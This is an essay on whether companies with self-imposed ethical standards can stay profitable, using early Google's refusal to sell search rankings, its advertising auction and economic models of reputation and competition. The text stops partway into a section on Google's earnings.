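# Whether a technology company with high standards can stay profitable: the evidence from early Google and since

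## What it means for a company with high standards to stay profitable

Some companies set themselves rules that are stricter than the law and close off some ways of making money. Academics have argued since the 1930s about whether managers may run a company like that. A more practical question is whether such a company can stay profitable and keep its rules once it is large and has outside shareholders. Google is a useful case because its founders wrote down their commitments, it became very profitable, and it later changed many of those commitments.

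One commitment concerned whether to sell places in search results, a choice search engines faced around 2000. GoTo, a search engine from early 1998, openly sold placement to the highest bidder. It signed distribution deals with Netscape and AOL in September 2000. Within about a year, according to ClickZ's *The FTC and Disclosure, Part 1*, every major search engine had some type of paid listing. Some sold paid placement, where a website pays for a higher rank. Others sold paid inclusion, where a website or seller pays to be listed in the results, whatever its rank.

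Google's founders, Sergey Brin and Larry Page, had written about the problem as doctoral students in *The Anatomy of a Large-Scale Hypertextual Web Search Engine* (1998). They described a major search engine that did not return a large airline's home page for searches on the airline's name. The airline had bought an expensive advertisement linked to that query, which a better search engine would have made unnecessary. They also mentioned OpenText, which reportedly sold the top places for particular queries, met an uproar and ceased to be a viable search engine. But they expected the market to tolerate bias that was harder to see.

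Before Google went public in 2004, its founders promised in the *Founders' IPO Letter* not to take money for search results, for inclusion in them or for more frequent updating. Google would sell advertisements and label them. Battelle (2004), who blogged about the search business, read the promise as "a swipe at Yahoo", a competitor. Years later, in Search Engine Land's *A Letter To The FTC Regarding Search Engine Disclosure Compliance*, a journalist complained to regulators about the growth of paid inclusion at Google.

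### Standards that pay and standards that cost

A standard here is a rule a company sets itself that goes beyond the law and rules out some profitable conduct. Google's promise was only partly a standard. In June 2002 staff of the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive business practices, wrote that search engines should clearly disclose paid placement to avoid deceiving people. Labelling advertisements was therefore close to compliance, but refusing payment for inclusion went further. The FTC staff asked only that search engines explain paid inclusion clearly, and they saw some good in it because it could bring more websites into an index, so a standard can be stricter than the law without everyone agreeing that it is better for the public.

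Some standards are self-financing, meaning that they earn back at least what they cost, through trust, recruitment or avoided harm. Others are costly, meaning that they lower the company's profit even over the long run. A standard's cost includes both the money the company spends and the sales it turns down.

A company can rarely tell in advance which kind a standard is. The FTC staff cited a survey by Consumers Union, a US consumer organisation, which asked internet users how they would react if a search engine clearly told them that some sites were prominent because they had paid. Thirty per cent said they would be less likely to use it, 10 per cent said more likely, and 56 per cent said it would make no difference. If people acted on these answers, a search engine that refused such payments might win some users from its rivals, and some advertising income with them. But people often do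 not do what they tell pollsters they will, and 60 per cent of those surveyed had not known that search engines took such fees, so few of them can have been choosing a search engine on that basis.

### Three claims about profit

People who say that high standards are compatible with profit may mean that the company still makes a profit, that it makes as much as it would without those standards, or that it makes more.

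Suppose one company has revenue of 100 and costs of 70, for a profit of 30, while a rival has the same revenue but costs of 97, for a profit of 3. Both adopt a standard that costs 5. How much profit each has left depends on how much the standard earns back.

| Standard earns back | Profit of company with costs of 70 | Profit of company with costs of 97 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25 | −2 |
| 3 | 28 | 1 |
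| 5 | 30 | 3 |
| 8 | 33 | 6 |

The company with costs of 70 makes a profit in every row, even the one where the standard brings in nothing. Its rival makes a loss unless the standard earns back at least 2. Either company's profit falls unless the standard earns back the full 5.

A rich company with high standards is therefore good evidence that the two can coexist, but it does little to show that the standards made the company rich. Alphabet, Google's parent company, is much closer to the company with costs of 70 than to its rival. Its operating income in the third quarter of 2026 was $40.58 billion on revenue of $127.58 billion, or about 32 per cent, according to Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026). Alphabet could absorb a standard that cost 5 per cent of revenue and still be one of the most profitable companies in the world.

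Shareholders would still lose from a fall in profit from 30 to 25, because investors who expected it to last would probably pay about a sixth less for the shares. John Paul Rollert, who teaches at the University of Chicago's business school, thinks companies should be willing to accept this sort of loss. In Chicago Booth's *Forget Maximizing Profit. Let's Be Merely Profitable* he points out that executives usually choose between the highest possible profit and a lower one, and seldom between raising profit and going bankrupt. That is true of the company with costs of 70, but the company with costs of 97 has much less profit to give up.

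### What it means to maximise for shareholders

The phrase "maximising for shareholders" is just as ambiguous. At its narrowest it means the highest possible earnings this quarter, which can be a poor guide to how a business is doing. In that same third quarter of 2026, Alphabet's operating income rose 30 per cent while its net income fell 24 per cent. Net income fell mainly because Alphabet lost $8.66 billion on shares and similar investments, compared with a gain of $10.73 billion a year earlier.

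A more sensible target is the company's long-run value, meaning what all its expected future profits are worth today. A shareholder-maximising company chooses whatever it expects to make this value highest. It will give up income now for more income later, so it will adopt any standard that it expects to more than pay for itself.

Much of Google's 2004 letter fits that description. The founders wrote that they tried to plan over three to five years, refused to give the usual quarterly forecasts, and accepted a duty to advance shareholders' interests. Under the heading "Don't be evil", they wrote that shareholders would be better served in the long term by a company that does good things, "even if we forgo some short term gains". This is the strongest of the three claims about profit, applied to the long run. The founders also warned that their long-term focus might be the wrong strategy.

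Other passages suggest a mission-driven company, one that states a purpose other than profit and says it will sometimes put that purpose first. The founders called serving users their "number one priority". They did not say what they would do if serving users permanently lowered the company's value, because they expected the two aims not to conflict. Only a standard that costs the company more than it earns can show which aim comes first, since a company that maximises shareholder value would also adopt standards that pay for themselves.

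### Friedman's position

In *A Friedman doctrine* (1970), the economist Milton Friedman made the best-known case against costly standards. He argued that a corporate executive is an employee of the company's owners and should run it as they wish, which generally means making as much money as possible while obeying the law and "ethical custom". People who quote only the essay's subtitle, that the social responsibility of business is to increase its profits, leave out those legal and ethical limits.

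Friedman's main argument was that an executive who puts social goals ahead of profit is spending other people's money. Suppose an executive cuts pollution by more than the law requires and by more than is good for the company. Shareholders pay through lower returns, customers through higher prices or employees through lower wages. The executive is in effect taxing these people and deciding how to spend the proceeds, which Friedman thought was a job for elected governments. He also doubted that executives would know how to spend the money well, or that they could keep doing it, since shareholders could fire them and customers could go to less scrupulous competitors.

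Friedman did, however, allow owners to set up a corporation for a purpose other than profit, such as running a hospital or a school. He also thought a sole proprietor was free to give up profit, because the money was his own. A large employer in a small town could pay for local amenities if that helped it recruit, and Friedman objected only to companies describing such self-interested spending as social responsibility. He therefore accepted standards that pay for themselves, and his objection applies to costly ones that neither the owners nor ethical custom require.

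Friedman did not explain what ethical custom includes. Boise State Pressbooks' *Part 4*, a chapter on business duties, argues that once companies must be ethical, much of the dispute between Friedman and his critics is about what ethics requires. Friedman ended his essay with a shorter condition, "open and free competition without deception or fraud". Under that condition, a search engine could sell its rankings with a clear label but not in secret.

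### What shareholders want besides money

In its broadest sense, maximising for shareholders means serving everything they care about, including their ethical preferences. Hart and Zingales (2017), in *Companies Should Maximize Shareholder Welfare Not Market Value*, accept Friedman's view that managers should serve shareholders but argue that shareholders want more than money. They ask why someone who would spend $100 of her own money to prevent $120 of pollution damage would not want a company she partly owns to do the same.

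Friedman would say that the company should make the money and let the shareholder spend it on good causes. Hart and Zingales agree when the good deed is separate from the business, as with gifts to charity, but disagree when the same act produces both the profit and the harm. In their example, Walmart sells high-capacity ammunition magazines, and a shareholder worried about mass killings may achieve less by giving her dividends to gun-control campaigns than Walmart would by not selling the magazines. Biased search results seem similar, since a shareholder has no practical way to correct them with her dividends.

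They then set out when shareholders would vote for the less profitable course. Call the profit from a clean policy C, the profit from a dirty policy D, and the harm that the dirty policy does to other people H. A shareholder gives that harm a weight w, between 0 (she ignores it) and 1 (she counts it in full). She votes for the clean policy if

C > D − w × H.

In one of their examples, a clean policy earns $100, while a dirty one earns $150 but causes $60 of pollution. Society does better with the clean policy, because the dirty one is worth only $90 after subtracting the harm. But a shareholder votes for the clean policy only if she gives a dollar of harm to others more than five sixths of the weight she gives a dollar of profit, which requires a lot of concern for strangers. If the pollution caused $200 of harm, a weight above one quarter would be enough. By this reasoning, shareholders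 will back some costly standards, mainly those that prevent a lot of harm for each dollar of lost profit.

Even a company whose shareholders prefer the clean policy may not keep it. Suppose the company is worth $100 under the clean policy and $150 under the dirty one. A bidder who cares only about money offers $120 for it and says that anyone who holds out will later have to sell for $110. Each small shareholder reasons that her own decision won't settle the outcome, so she feels little responsibility for it and takes the $120. The bidder then switches to the dirty policy and owns a company worth $150. Nobody has the same incentive to do the reverse, because a buyer who paid $150 for a dirty company and cleaned it up would own one worth $100. Hart and Zingales call the result "amoral drift".

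Hart and Zingales add that US court decisions and takeover defences have made such bids much harder, so the drift may now be weaker. They think it can persist because many directors wrongly believe that the law obliges them to maximise the share price. A founder who wants to prevent the drift can keep voting control through dual-class shares, two kinds of share with equal rights to profit but unequal votes. Hart and Zingales name Google and Facebook as examples and warn that companies with dual-class shares have their own governance problems.

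Hart and Zingales acknowledge that their theory has practical weaknesses. Managers could pass off their own interests as ethics, and finding out what thousands of shareholders want is expensive. One remedy they favour is to let shareholders vote on company policy. Their later paper, *The New Corporate Governance*, describes a sharp rise in shareholder pressure on environmental and social issues, some of it for actions that may reduce a company's market value.

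### May they, can they, do they, should they?

In *Corporate Social Responsibility Through an Economic Lens*, Reinhardt, Stavins and Vietor (2008) define corporate social responsibility as "sacrificing profits in the social interest". This definition includes standards that reduce profits but excludes those that pay for themselves. They then ask whether companies may sacrifice profits in this way, whether they can, whether they do and whether they should.

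They conclude that US courts in practice leave managers wide discretion to take on costs for the sake of high standards. Whether a company can keep doing so depends on the competition it faces. A company that bears a cost its rivals avoid may lose customers or struggle to raise capital, and it may eventually be taken over or close. Companies that avoid this often have some protection from competition, such as market power, which is the ability to raise prices or lower quality without losing so many customers that the change is unprofitable.

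Reinhardt and colleagues found little evidence that companies sacrifice profit to act responsibly, and they explain why such evidence is hard to get. Whole industries often adopt a practice together, so there are no other companies to compare them with. An action may reduce profit at first and more than make up for it later. Managers also describe profitable decisions as responsible, and sometimes justify responsible ones as profitable. Reinhardt and colleagues cautiously support allowing companies to sacrifice profit where regulation is too weak, as an addition to regulation and not a replacement. Their article is mostly about environmental protection, so its conclusions do not automatically apply to search engines.

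Google's record has most to offer on whether companies can and whether they do, and those two questions take up most of what follows. Five dates give the outline of that record:

- 1998: Brin and Page founded Google.
- 2004: Google floated on the stock market in August, with dual-class shares that gave the founders extra votes.
- 2015: Google became part of a new parent company, Alphabet. Page, who had been Google's chief executive since 2011, moved up to run Alphabet, and Brin became its president, a post listed in Boardroom Alpha's *Alphabet Inc (GOOGL) 2026 Annual Meeting*.
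- 2019: Page and Brin gave up their executive posts. They stayed on the board and kept a majority of the votes.
- 2026: Alphabet entered the year having just passed $400 billion in annual revenue for the first time, as its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told investors on Alphabet's *2025 Q4 Earnings Call*. In the third quarter Google Search and related services still brought in about half of its revenue.

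## How high standards can pay for themselves, and when they cannot

Google's founders told investors in 2004 that a company that does good things would serve shareholders better in the long term. Many people believe this of companies in general. The belief combines several claims, and it helps to take them separately because some are much easier to defend than others:

1. High standards earn a company the trust of its users and staff.
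2. That trust brings in revenue or lowers costs.
3. The gain is larger than the income the company turns down.
4. Rivals without the standard cannot undercut the company and take its customers.
5. The company keeps the standard even after it could profit by dropping it.

Even a standard that pays for itself may not last. Cheaper rivals can drive the company out of business, or the company can be tempted into dropping the standard.

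### Trust from users and staff

Paul Graham's *Be Good* (2008) is an unusually direct statement of the optimistic case. Y Combinator, which Graham helped to start and which funds and advises start-ups, told founders to make something people want and not to worry too much about making money at first. He noticed that, taken together, this advice describes a charity, and that some very successful companies had behaved like one. Google carried no advertisements for over a year and looked to him like a non-profit then. Craigslist, the classified advertising site, earned less than it could have, but most start-ups would gladly have swapped places with it.

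Graham thought that benevolence improves a start-up's morale, which matters because nearly all start-ups come close to failure, and people who expect to fail stop working. When the blogging service Blogger ran out of money and everyone else left, Evan Williams carried on, partly because thousands of people's blogs depended on him. Graham thought benevolence also makes other people want to help. He said he had spent more time on Octopart, a search site for industrial components, than on most of the companies he had funded. A large distributor was trying to make Octopart remove its prices, and he thought Octopart's founders were in the right. He expected the most valuable help to come from recruits, since the best programmers can work anywhere and tend to be idealistic.

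Graham ranked guidance highest among the benefits. Two or three founders face a thousand possible choices, and they can decide by following the rule "do whatever's best for your users." He compared this to telling the truth, because people who tell the truth don't have to remember what they said before.

His evidence came from watching the 80 start-ups Y Combinator had funded, 57 of which were still alive. He did not compare the more benevolent ones with the rest, so we cannot tell from the essay how much benevolence helped. Most of his examples also come from a stage when a company has little income to give up. They support the idea that trust is useful, but offer little evidence about whether it is worth more than the income a large company gives up to keep it.

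The economist Robert Frank proposed a more general mechanism in *Can Socially Responsible Firms Survive in a Competitive Environment?* (1996). It concerns commitment problems, in which both sides would gain from a deal but one fears the other will later take advantage. A customer may turn down a good product because she cannot check its quality first. An engineer may turn down a job because the employer could break its promises after he moves.

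Frank argues that honest people can solve such problems because others can often recognise them. He asks readers to imagine losing an envelope with $10,000 in cash inside and their name and address on the front. Most people can think of a friend they feel sure would return it, although they have never seen that friend in such a position. Someone like that is worth hiring for a job in which cheating would be hard to detect. Frank thinks a responsible company has the same advantage over an opportunistic rival in dealing with employees, customers and other companies. He adds that many people prefer to deal with responsible companies even when they know their own purchases are too small to change anything.

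Frank emphasizes recruitment, because most people like to feel that their work does some good. They may accept lower pay for such work, or better candidates may apply for the same pay. Reinhardt and colleagues found the evidence on pay inconclusive. Most comparisons show lower wages at non-profits than at for-profit companies, but the gap disappears once researchers allow for differences between workers and between employers. That is evidence against a large wage discount, but it does not rule out that responsible companies hire better people for the same pay, since ability is hard to measure.

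The comparison between friends and companies is imperfect because people get to know their friends over many years but know most companies through products and publicity, and publicity can mislead. Bénabou and Tirole (2009), in *Individual and Corporate Social Responsibility*, point out that Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001 after an accounting fraud, was a huge donor to good causes. In 2007, a year before its government rescue, the insurer AIG issued one of the most impressive brochures about its own social responsibility. Bénabou and Tirole also argue that people give less credit for heavily publicized good deeds because they suspect the motive.

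Companies therefore earn trust more easily with standards that outsiders can check. Users can see whether a search engine labels its advertisements, but they cannot see whether payments affect the ranking of the other results. In *Corporations in the Economy of Esteem*, Frank and Pettit (2018) consider whether a desire for public esteem could improve companies' behaviour, and think the obstacles may be considerable. Their suggested remedies include public commitments by senior leaders and delayed disclosure of a company's internal deliberations.

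### Whether the gain covers the cost

Even real trust may bring in little money. In the Consumers Union survey, more than half of internet users said that learning about paid placement would not affect their choice of search engine. And if a standard is profitable, a company that maximises shareholder returns should not need a rule to make it follow that standard.

Bénabou and Tirole argue that managers often fail to do what is profitable in the long run, because their pay and their jobs depend heavily on recent results. A manager can raise this year's profit by breaking an understanding with staff or suppliers, but the company later finds it harder to attract motivated workers. Cutting spending on safety or pollution control also raises profit now, while the lawsuits, boycotts and clean-up costs come later. A rule that prevents such decisions can benefit both shareholders and the public.

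Bénabou and Tirole distinguish this from two other things that people call corporate responsibility. In the first, customers, investors or employees want a company to do good on their behalf and are willing to pay for it, as when Starbucks sells fair trade coffee. The company passes the cost on and loses nothing. In the second, managers or directors give the company's money to causes they like, and profit falls. Friedman objected to this kind of spending. Bénabou and Tirole also cite an argument that small amounts of responsible spending may raise profit while larger amounts do not.

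Reinhardt and colleagues list six conditions under which a company can go on doing things that benefit people other than its customers:

- Regulation makes its competitors do the same.
- The action costs nothing, as when a restaurant gives leftover food to a homeless shelter.
- It saves more than it costs, as some energy-saving equipment does.
- It raises revenue, either directly or through goodwill.
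- It puts the company in a better position with regulators.
- It encourages new regulation that rivals will find harder to meet.

A search engine that refuses payment for its rankings could hope for more revenue through goodwill and less trouble with regulators, but it would struggle to meet any of the other four conditions. Reinhardt and colleagues observe that all six depend on government intervention, imperfect competition or both. None would be available in an unregulated market with many identical companies.

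### Rivals without the standard

The economist Andrei Shleifer argued in *Does Competition Destroy Ethical Behavior?* (2004) that competition spreads much of the conduct that people blame on greed. A factory owner might prefer not to employ children, but if a competitor hires them, cuts its costs and lowers its prices, the owner must charge less too. His income falls, and he can no longer afford to be as principled. If competition is fierce enough, he has to hire children or close.

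Shleifer saw the same process in the technology bubble of the late 1990s, when companies competed for investors' money. A company that exaggerated its earnings could raise capital more cheaply, pay staff in share options and buy other companies with its own shares. Many young technology companies covered their running costs by issuing shares, and Shleifer thought some might not have survived without creative accounting. He thought investors might eventually punish a company that misled them, but an honest rival might have disappeared by then.

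He was more hopeful about whole societies. Competition makes countries richer, and he expected richer countries to spend more on ethical behaviour and to enforce it better. That would not help a company that had already lost its customers to a less scrupulous one.

In *The Morality of Markets* (2023), Dewatripont and Tirole dispute the claim that stronger competition generally lowers standards. They agree that when customers can switch easily, a supplier with a strict standard loses more of them. But competition also reduces the profit on each sale, so the supplier loses less money with each customer who leaves. In their model these effects cancel out exactly if prices can adjust, the cost of a higher standard rises in proportion to output, and the supplier cares about the consequences of its conduct in proportion to how much it sells.

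Suppose a standard adds $3 to the cost of each unit, and customers dislike it enough that the owner must cut the price by $2 to keep sales unchanged. The standard then costs her $5 a unit. If she values the good it does at $6 a unit, she will adopt it whether her profit on each unit was $20 or $7 beforehand. But if competition had already reduced that profit to $4, she would lose $1 on every sale and could not keep the standard for long, however much she cared about it.

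Dewatripont and Tirole recognise this exception. They find that in markets where customers prefer the less ethical product, very ethical suppliers facing intense competition end up copying less ethical ones. They suggest protecting such suppliers from profit-seeking competitors rather than weakening competition policy for everyone.

Dewatripont and Tirole disagree with Shleifer mainly about how a fall in income affects an owner. Shleifer's factory owner gives up more of his principles as he gets poorer. The owner in Dewatripont and Tirole's model weighs money against ethics at the same rate whatever she earns, unless she faces a loss. Shleifer's assumption seems more realistic for a small business whose owner lives off the profits. It is less clear how either assumption applies to a listed company with thousands of shareholders.

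Fixed prices also change the result. More competition then moves standards in the direction customers prefer, whether laxer or stricter. A free search engine is close to this case because it cannot attract users with a lower price. If users want unbiased results and can recognise them, competition for users should support that standard.

None of this helps a company whose standard costs more than it can afford. The legal scholar Mark Roe (2021), in *Corporate Purpose and Corporate Competition*, argues, like Reinhardt and colleagues, that a company's ability to pay for high standards depends on its market power. If activists persuade a company with market power to pay its staff much more than their work brings in, it can cover the cost out of its extra profit, and it can still raise capital as long as its return stays above what investors expect elsewhere. A review of Roe's article in Jotwell,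 an online law journal, traces the point to Friedman's *Capitalism and Freedom* (1962), which discussed social responsibility in a chapter on monopoly.

Roe thinks it matters little how a company gained its market power. It may have faced little competition from the start, or it may have beaten strong competitors through skill, scale or a network that becomes more useful as more people join. He adds that large, visible profits attract political attention, so a dominant company may give up some of them to protect the rest. Its managers also have more freedom to follow their consciences, because weak competition makes it harder for shareholders to make them put profit first.

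So a dominant company can often keep a costly standard without being undercut because its market position protects it, and the standard itself may contribute nothing. *Strategic Leadership in Corporate Social Responsibility* (Albuquerque and Cabral, 2022) describes how a standard could itself help the company financially. In its model, shareholders who care only about money commit their company to a mission beyond profit. Competitors, or companies elsewhere in the supply chain, change their behaviour in response, which leaves those shareholders better off. This depends on other companies believing that the commitment will last.

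### The temptation to drop a standard

A company that has earned people's trust can make money by abusing it. In *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, Klein and Leffler (1981) asked when a company will resist doing so. They imagined a market in which courts do not enforce promises and customers cannot judge quality until they have bought. In this market, if a company sells poor goods at the price of good ones, every customer hears about it and stops buying from it.

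Klein and Leffler showed that under perfect competition, the threat of losing every customer does not stop a company from cheating on quality. The price only just covers the cost of making good products, so an honest company earns nothing extra from future sales and has nothing to lose by cheating. Customers expect this and refuse to pay for quality they cannot check. High quality survives only if the price is high enough above cost that an honest company's future profits are worth more than the one-off gain from cheating. Adam Smith made a similar observation in 1776, when he explained that goldsmiths earn high wages because their customers trust them with precious metals.

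Bar-Isaac (2004), in *Imperfect competition and commitment*, puts the condition in a form that is easy to calculate. Suppose a company earns H in every year that it keeps its standard, B in the year it breaks it and L in every year after that. It values a dollar of next year's profit at δ dollars today. This number, the discount factor, lies between 0 and 1, and a patient company has one close to 1. Keeping the standard for ever is worth H + δH + δ²H and so on, which adds up to H/(1 − δ). Breaking it is worth B now and L from next year. The company keeps its standard if

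H/(1 − δ) ≥ B + δL/(1 − δ),

which simplifies to

δ ≥ (B − H)/(B − L).

If H = 100, B = 130 and L = 60, breaking the standard brings in an extra 30 once and then costs 40 every year, because many users leave. The threshold is 30/70, or 0.43, so even a fairly impatient company keeps its promise. If users have nowhere else to go and L is 98, the company still gains 30 but loses only 2 a year afterwards, and the threshold rises to 30/32, or 0.94. Investors who care only about money and want a return of more than about 7 per cent a year would then prefer the company to break the standard.

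These figures are based on users finding out within a year. If they take three years, the company collects its extra 30 three times before anyone leaves, so it has to be more patient to turn that money down.

| Yearly profit once users know (L) | Discount factor needed if users find out after one year | Discount factor needed if users find out after three years |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 0.43 | 0.75 |
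| 90 | 0.75 | 0.91 |
| 98 | 0.94 | 0.98 |

Klein and Leffler also noted in a footnote that if customers share information badly or forget, the price has to be further above cost to keep a company honest. This is a particular problem for search rankings, since Brin and Page expected the market to tolerate bias that was hard to see.

A company can make its promise more believable by spending money it could not recover if customers left, such as on building a brand. Klein and Leffler found that this spending gives the company more to lose. A public promise may work in a similar way, because users and journalists are more likely to notice when the company breaks it. Graham wrote that any company can adopt the motto "Don't be evil", but people will then hold the company to it.

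Klein and Leffler assumed that managers want only wealth and place no value on honesty itself. Their model therefore describes what a company that maximises shareholder value would do. A mission-driven company might keep a standard even when δ is below the threshold, but it would make less money.

### Two effects of market power

Market power thus affects high standards in two opposite ways. It gives a company enough profit to afford a costly standard, as Roe argues. But it also reduces the penalty for dropping one, because users who dislike the change have few alternatives. Graham described this second effect when he wrote that small companies have to charm their customers because they cannot bully them, but "you can stay big by being mean".

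Fierce competition does not solve the problem either. If H counts only profit above a normal return on capital, perfect competition pushes it down to zero. L is also zero, so the threshold becomes B/B, or 1, and no company is patient enough to keep its promise. In the model, promises are therefore easiest to sustain somewhere in between, where a company earns good profits but would lose many of them if its users left.

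Bar-Isaac showed that more competition can make a company's promise of high quality either more or less credible. Competition lowers the profit from keeping the promise, the profit from breaking it and the profit afterwards, but at different rates. In one of his examples, a company can credibly promise high quality when it has between 3 and 23 rivals. With fewer rivals it would lose too little by cheating, and with more it would earn too little by being honest. In another example, a company makes more money with 4 rivals than with 3, because customers believe its promises only when there are 4. These numbers depend on the demand and costs he chose, so there is no reason to expect them to hold for search engines.

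Wolitzky (2026), in *Competition with Imperfectly Observed Offers*, finds a different benefit from competition in markets where prices are fixed and buyers get only a rough impression of quality. If there is a single seller, buyers must sometimes refuse to buy, because a seller sure of a sale would cut quality. With several sellers, one who cuts quality is less likely to make the best impression and win the sale, so buyers can be less suspicious and more sales go through. Wolitzky's examples are healthcare and procurement, but free online services have some of the same features. In his model, though, nobody trades if buyers' impressions are too unreliable, however many sellers there are.

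A dominant company may still have a reason to keep its standards, because its dominance may not last. Graham thought large companies can treat customers badly only until conditions change and the customers escape. He believed this had begun to happen to Microsoft. The company had become known for opening up the market for cheap personal computers, but by 2008 its users were unhappy and its share price had been flat for years, though Graham did not show that one caused the other. He called "Don't be evil" a possible "elixir of corporate youth" that might save Google from the same decline.

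The reputation model gives an idea of how much this might be worth. Take a company with a discount factor of 0.9 whose users have nowhere else to go. Breaking its standard brings in 30 now but loses it 2 a year afterwards. Those losses are worth only 18 today, so a company that maximises value for shareholders breaks the standard. Suppose instead that there is a 1 per cent chance each year that a good alternative appears. If one does, the company earns 60 a year from then on if it broke its standard, and still earns 100 if it kept it. The expected cost of breaking the standard rises to more than 45, which exceeds the gain of 30, so the company keeps it.

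This result assumes that users remember which companies kept their promises, perhaps decades later, and that a company that broke its promise cannot win them back by reforming once a competitor appears. It also assumes that the decision-maker cares about profits that far ahead. A chief executive who expects to leave in three years has about a 3 per cent chance of still being in charge when the alternative arrives.

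## Early Google: what it refused to do and what it earned, 1998 to 2004

Brin and Page distrusted advertising before they sold any. In an appendix to *The Anatomy of a Large-Scale Hypertextual Web Search Engine*, they reported that one of the top results for "cellular phone" on their prototype was a study of how phone calls distract drivers. The study ranked highly because of the links pointing to it, but a search engine that sold cellular phone ads would have had trouble justifying the result to its advertisers. Brin and Page expected any search engine funded by advertising to be "inherently biased towards the advertisers and away from the needs of the consumers".

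They also thought that good results would reduce advertising income, because people who find what they want need fewer advertisements. Some advertisers would still pay to get customers to switch products or to promote something new. Even so, they concluded that it was crucial to have a competitive search engine that was transparent and belonged to the academic world.

Brin and Page incorporated Google in September 1998, and it first tried to make money by licensing its search technology to other websites. In 1999 it had revenue of $220,000 and lost $6.1 million, according to its *Form S-1*, the prospectus it filed in April 2004 for its public share offering. It began selling advertisements early in 2000 and lost another $14.7 million that year. By 2003 advertisers supplied about 95 per cent of its revenue.

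Google gave up transparency too. Brin and Page had published PageRank, their method of ranking pages by the links between them, but by 2004 Google kept most of its ranking technology secret. It told investors that it withheld the details because some people try to manipulate search results. Manipulation was a real problem, which Brin and Page had complained about in 1998, but secrecy also made Google's most important promise harder to check.

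### What Google promised users

Paul Buchheit, Google's 23rd employee, coined the motto "Don't be evil", according to the Los Angeles Times' *FriendFeed*. He also created Gmail and an early version of AdSense, the programme that puts Google's advertisements on other companies' websites. The motto alone doesn't rule out any particular practice, because people disagree about what is evil. The founders made it more specific in their 2004 letter by using it as the heading for their refusal to sell search results.

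The prospectus contains the fullest version of the promises. Google undertook:

- not to accept payment for ranking or inclusion in its search results, or for updating a site's entry more often;
- to make it clear to users if payment influenced any element of a results page;
- to show relevant and useful advertisements that did not annoyingly interrupt people;
- not to charge merchants for inclusion in Froogle, its search engine for products.

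Google compared itself to a newspaper whose articles are independent of its advertising, and said it applied this principle to all its products. After going public, Google repeated on its website that it did not sell placement in its results or higher rankings.

Google also called pop-up advertisements abusive, along with advertisements that take over a whole page. Pop-ups open in a new window over the page someone is reading, and Google's free browser toolbar blocked them. Google also had a commercial reason to object, which was that such tactics could make people dislike internet advertising and use the internet less. Blocking pop-ups cost Google little, because its own advertisements were mostly plain text and the lost income was that of other websites.

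Clear labels set Google apart from some of its rivals. In 2001 Commercial Alert, a campaign group, complained to the FTC about search engines that mixed advertisements into their results. Its director, Gary Ruskin, accused them of having "chosen crass commercialism over editorial integrity", as Information Today reported. The complaint did not name Google. The FTC's *Complaint Requesting Investigation of Various Internet Search Engine Companies for Paid Placement* (2002) reports that staff looked at 12 search sites belonging to seven companies, and that 11 of the sites put paid listings in a separate place. Some used plain labels such as "Sponsored Links". Others used "Resources", "Spotlight" or "Products and Services", which would tell few people that a company had paid, and some used no label. The staff thought that none of the companies selling paid inclusion explained it adequately.

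### Why relevant advertisements made more money

Google's first advertisers paid each time Google displayed their advertisement, so an irrelevant advertisement earned Google as much as a useful one, at least until the advertiser noticed that it brought in no customers. Google's *Form 10-K* (2006) states that early in 2002 the company began charging advertisers on AdWords, its self-service advertising programme, only when someone clicked their advertisement.

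GoTo charged advertisers by the click before Google did. It renamed itself Overture in October 2001, and by the end of 2002 it had about 80,000 advertisers. Its editors checked that listings were relevant to the search, but the bid alone determined the order of those that passed, according to Overture Services' *Form 10-K* (2003).

Google combined the bid with the click-through rate, which is the share of people shown an advertisement who click on it, and with other measures of relevance. It did not disclose the exact formula. The simplest version would multiply the two:

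expected income per display = price per click × click-through rate.

Suppose one advertiser bids $2.00 a click and 0.5 per cent of people click its ad, while another bids $0.60 and 4 per cent click. For simplicity, assume each pays what it bid.

| Advertiser | Bid per click | Click-through rate | Income from 1,000 displays |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $2.00 | 0.5% | $10 |
| B | $0.60 | 4% | $24 |

Ranking by bid alone puts A first, although B earns Google more than twice as much and far more people find it useful. Multiplying each bid by its click-through rate puts B first. Google's income would usually have been lower than these figures, because AdWords reduced the price to no more than one cent above the next highest bid.

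Google had therefore designed an auction in which its standard of showing relevant advertisements paid for itself. Even so, it warned investors that it might remove advertisements with low click-through rates, and that this could temporarily reduce its revenue.

The conflict that Brin and Page had described in 1998 persisted under the auction. The auction gave Google a reason to choose the most useful advertisements available, but no reason to show fewer of them or to make its unpaid results so good that people ignored the advertisements beside them. Google itself listed the number and prominence of advertisements on a page among the factors that determined how much money it made.

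Google also owed something to Overture, which sold placement in search results. Overture sued Google in April 2002 for infringing a patent on bidding for position in those results. Google denied infringement and argued that the patent was invalid. Yahoo inherited the case when it bought Overture, and Google settled its disputes with Yahoo in 2004. The non-recurring part of the settlement cost Google $201 million, about half its net income that year.

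### What the founders promised shareholders

Google's founders expected their principles to benefit shareholders in the long term. Their willingness to "forgo some short term gains" may sound like a promise to put principle before profit, but elsewhere in the letter they said they would sacrifice short-term results when doing so was "in the best long term interest of our shareholders". They also wrote that Google had a responsibility to the world, because a well-functioning society needs free and unbiased access to good information, and added two sentences later that meeting this responsibility would increase the company's value to shareholders.

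Elsewhere in its prospectus, Google called putting users first the most effective and "ultimately the most profitable" way to accomplish its mission. It said it did not intend to compromise its focus on users for "short-term economic gain".

The founders were therefore predicting that their standards would earn back their cost in the long run, which is weaker than promising to keep them even if they didn't. But few companies would use a prospectus to promise investors permanently lower returns, so the wording may understate what the founders were prepared to give up.

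The founders came closer to accepting a real cost in their plans for a charitable foundation. They planned to give it about 1 per cent of Google's equity and profits in some form, and hoped it might one day do more for the world than Google itself. Google contributed $90 million to the foundation in 2005, about 6 per cent of that year's net income, but this gift did not require the company to give up any profitable activity.

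The other passage is about developing countries, where Google offered local versions of its services without recovering their cost. Google described this as both a social good and a long-term business investment. If Google meant both, the decision cannot show which aim it would have chosen if the two had conflicted.

Gmail tested whether the same reasoning applied to privacy. It showed advertisements matched to the content of people's messages, and the founders admitted in the letter that this had raised concerns and could harm Google's reputation. They kept the advertisements and said that Gmail protected its users' privacy. Two years later Page wrote in Google's *2005 Founders' Letter* that the company's interests and its users' were "well aligned", because if anything bad happened to users' privacy, Google would lose their trust and then their business. That would be true only if users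 found out and could easily switch to another service. None of the promises in the prospectus limited how much Google could learn about its users, so a company could keep every promise and still collect a great deal of personal information.

### What Google earned

Google first made a profit in 2001, and its revenue grew nearly 37-fold over the next three years.

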